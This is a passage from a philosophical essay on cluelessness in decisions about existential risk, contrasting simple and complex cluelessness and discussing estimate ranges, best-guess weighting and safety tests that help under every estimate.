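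Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. It affects even trivial acts, since these too eventually change who is born. *Probing the Improbable* discusses a version of it, the objection that perhaps we should never drop a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. The paper replies that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to lead to disaster, so the two possibilities balance and we can ignore both.

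The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls cases like the pencil "simple cluelessness" and contrasts them with "complex cluelessness", where we have many reasons on each side and no agreed way of weighing them. For example, research on geoengineering might give the world an emergency remedy or weaken the effort to cut emissions. It might prevent wars over food and water, or start one over who sets the temperature. These reasons are unrelated, so we have no more reason to think they balance than that they don't. Most technologies that people seriously propose to ban involve complex cluelessness.

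Complex cluelessness brings back a form of paralysis. Suppose reasonable estimates of how developing a technology would change existential risk range from a decrease of two percentage points to an increase of three. If one option counts as better only when every reasonable estimate favours it, neither developing nor abstaining is better. This rule permits both options, so it gives someone who has to choose no more guidance than the earlier rule against all existential risk, which forbade every option.

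One reply is to decide by a single best guess. If every estimate in the range gets equal weight, developing raises risk by half a percentage point on average, so abstaining is safer. But giving slightly more weight to the hopeful estimates would reverse that conclusion, and there may be no evidence that favours either weighting. That makes the choice uncomfortably arbitrary when the whole future of humanity is at stake.

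Another reply is that we are less clueless about extinction than about other things. Most effects of an action fade or mix with other effects, but extinction is permanent, so an action that clearly prevents it has one large effect that nothing later can undo. This reply works when the direct effect is larger than the indirect effects could plausibly be. If abstaining from a technology removes a 10% chance of killing everyone, and its side effects could change the risk by at most two percentage points in either direction, abstaining is clearly safer. The reply works badly for asteroids. A telescope that removed all the danger from large asteroids would reduce existential risk by at most about one in a million over a century, and the money spent on it, or the rockets people built because of it, could easily have a larger effect in either direction.

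We could also set the distant effects aside and decide by those we can foresee, such as lives saved by a new medicine. This is reasonable for people who give most weight to the living. But people who give future generations equal weight would be ignoring nearly everything that matters, by their own view, because it is hard to predict.

Some choices can be made even under complex cluelessness. If extra safety tests in the example would make the technology half a percentage point less dangerous, whatever its other effects, the range would run from lowering risk by 2.5 points to raising it by 2.5. It would still be unclear whether developing the technology is better than abstaining, but developing it with the tests would be better than developing it without them on every estimate. A government could therefore require the tests without having decided whether the technology should be developed.
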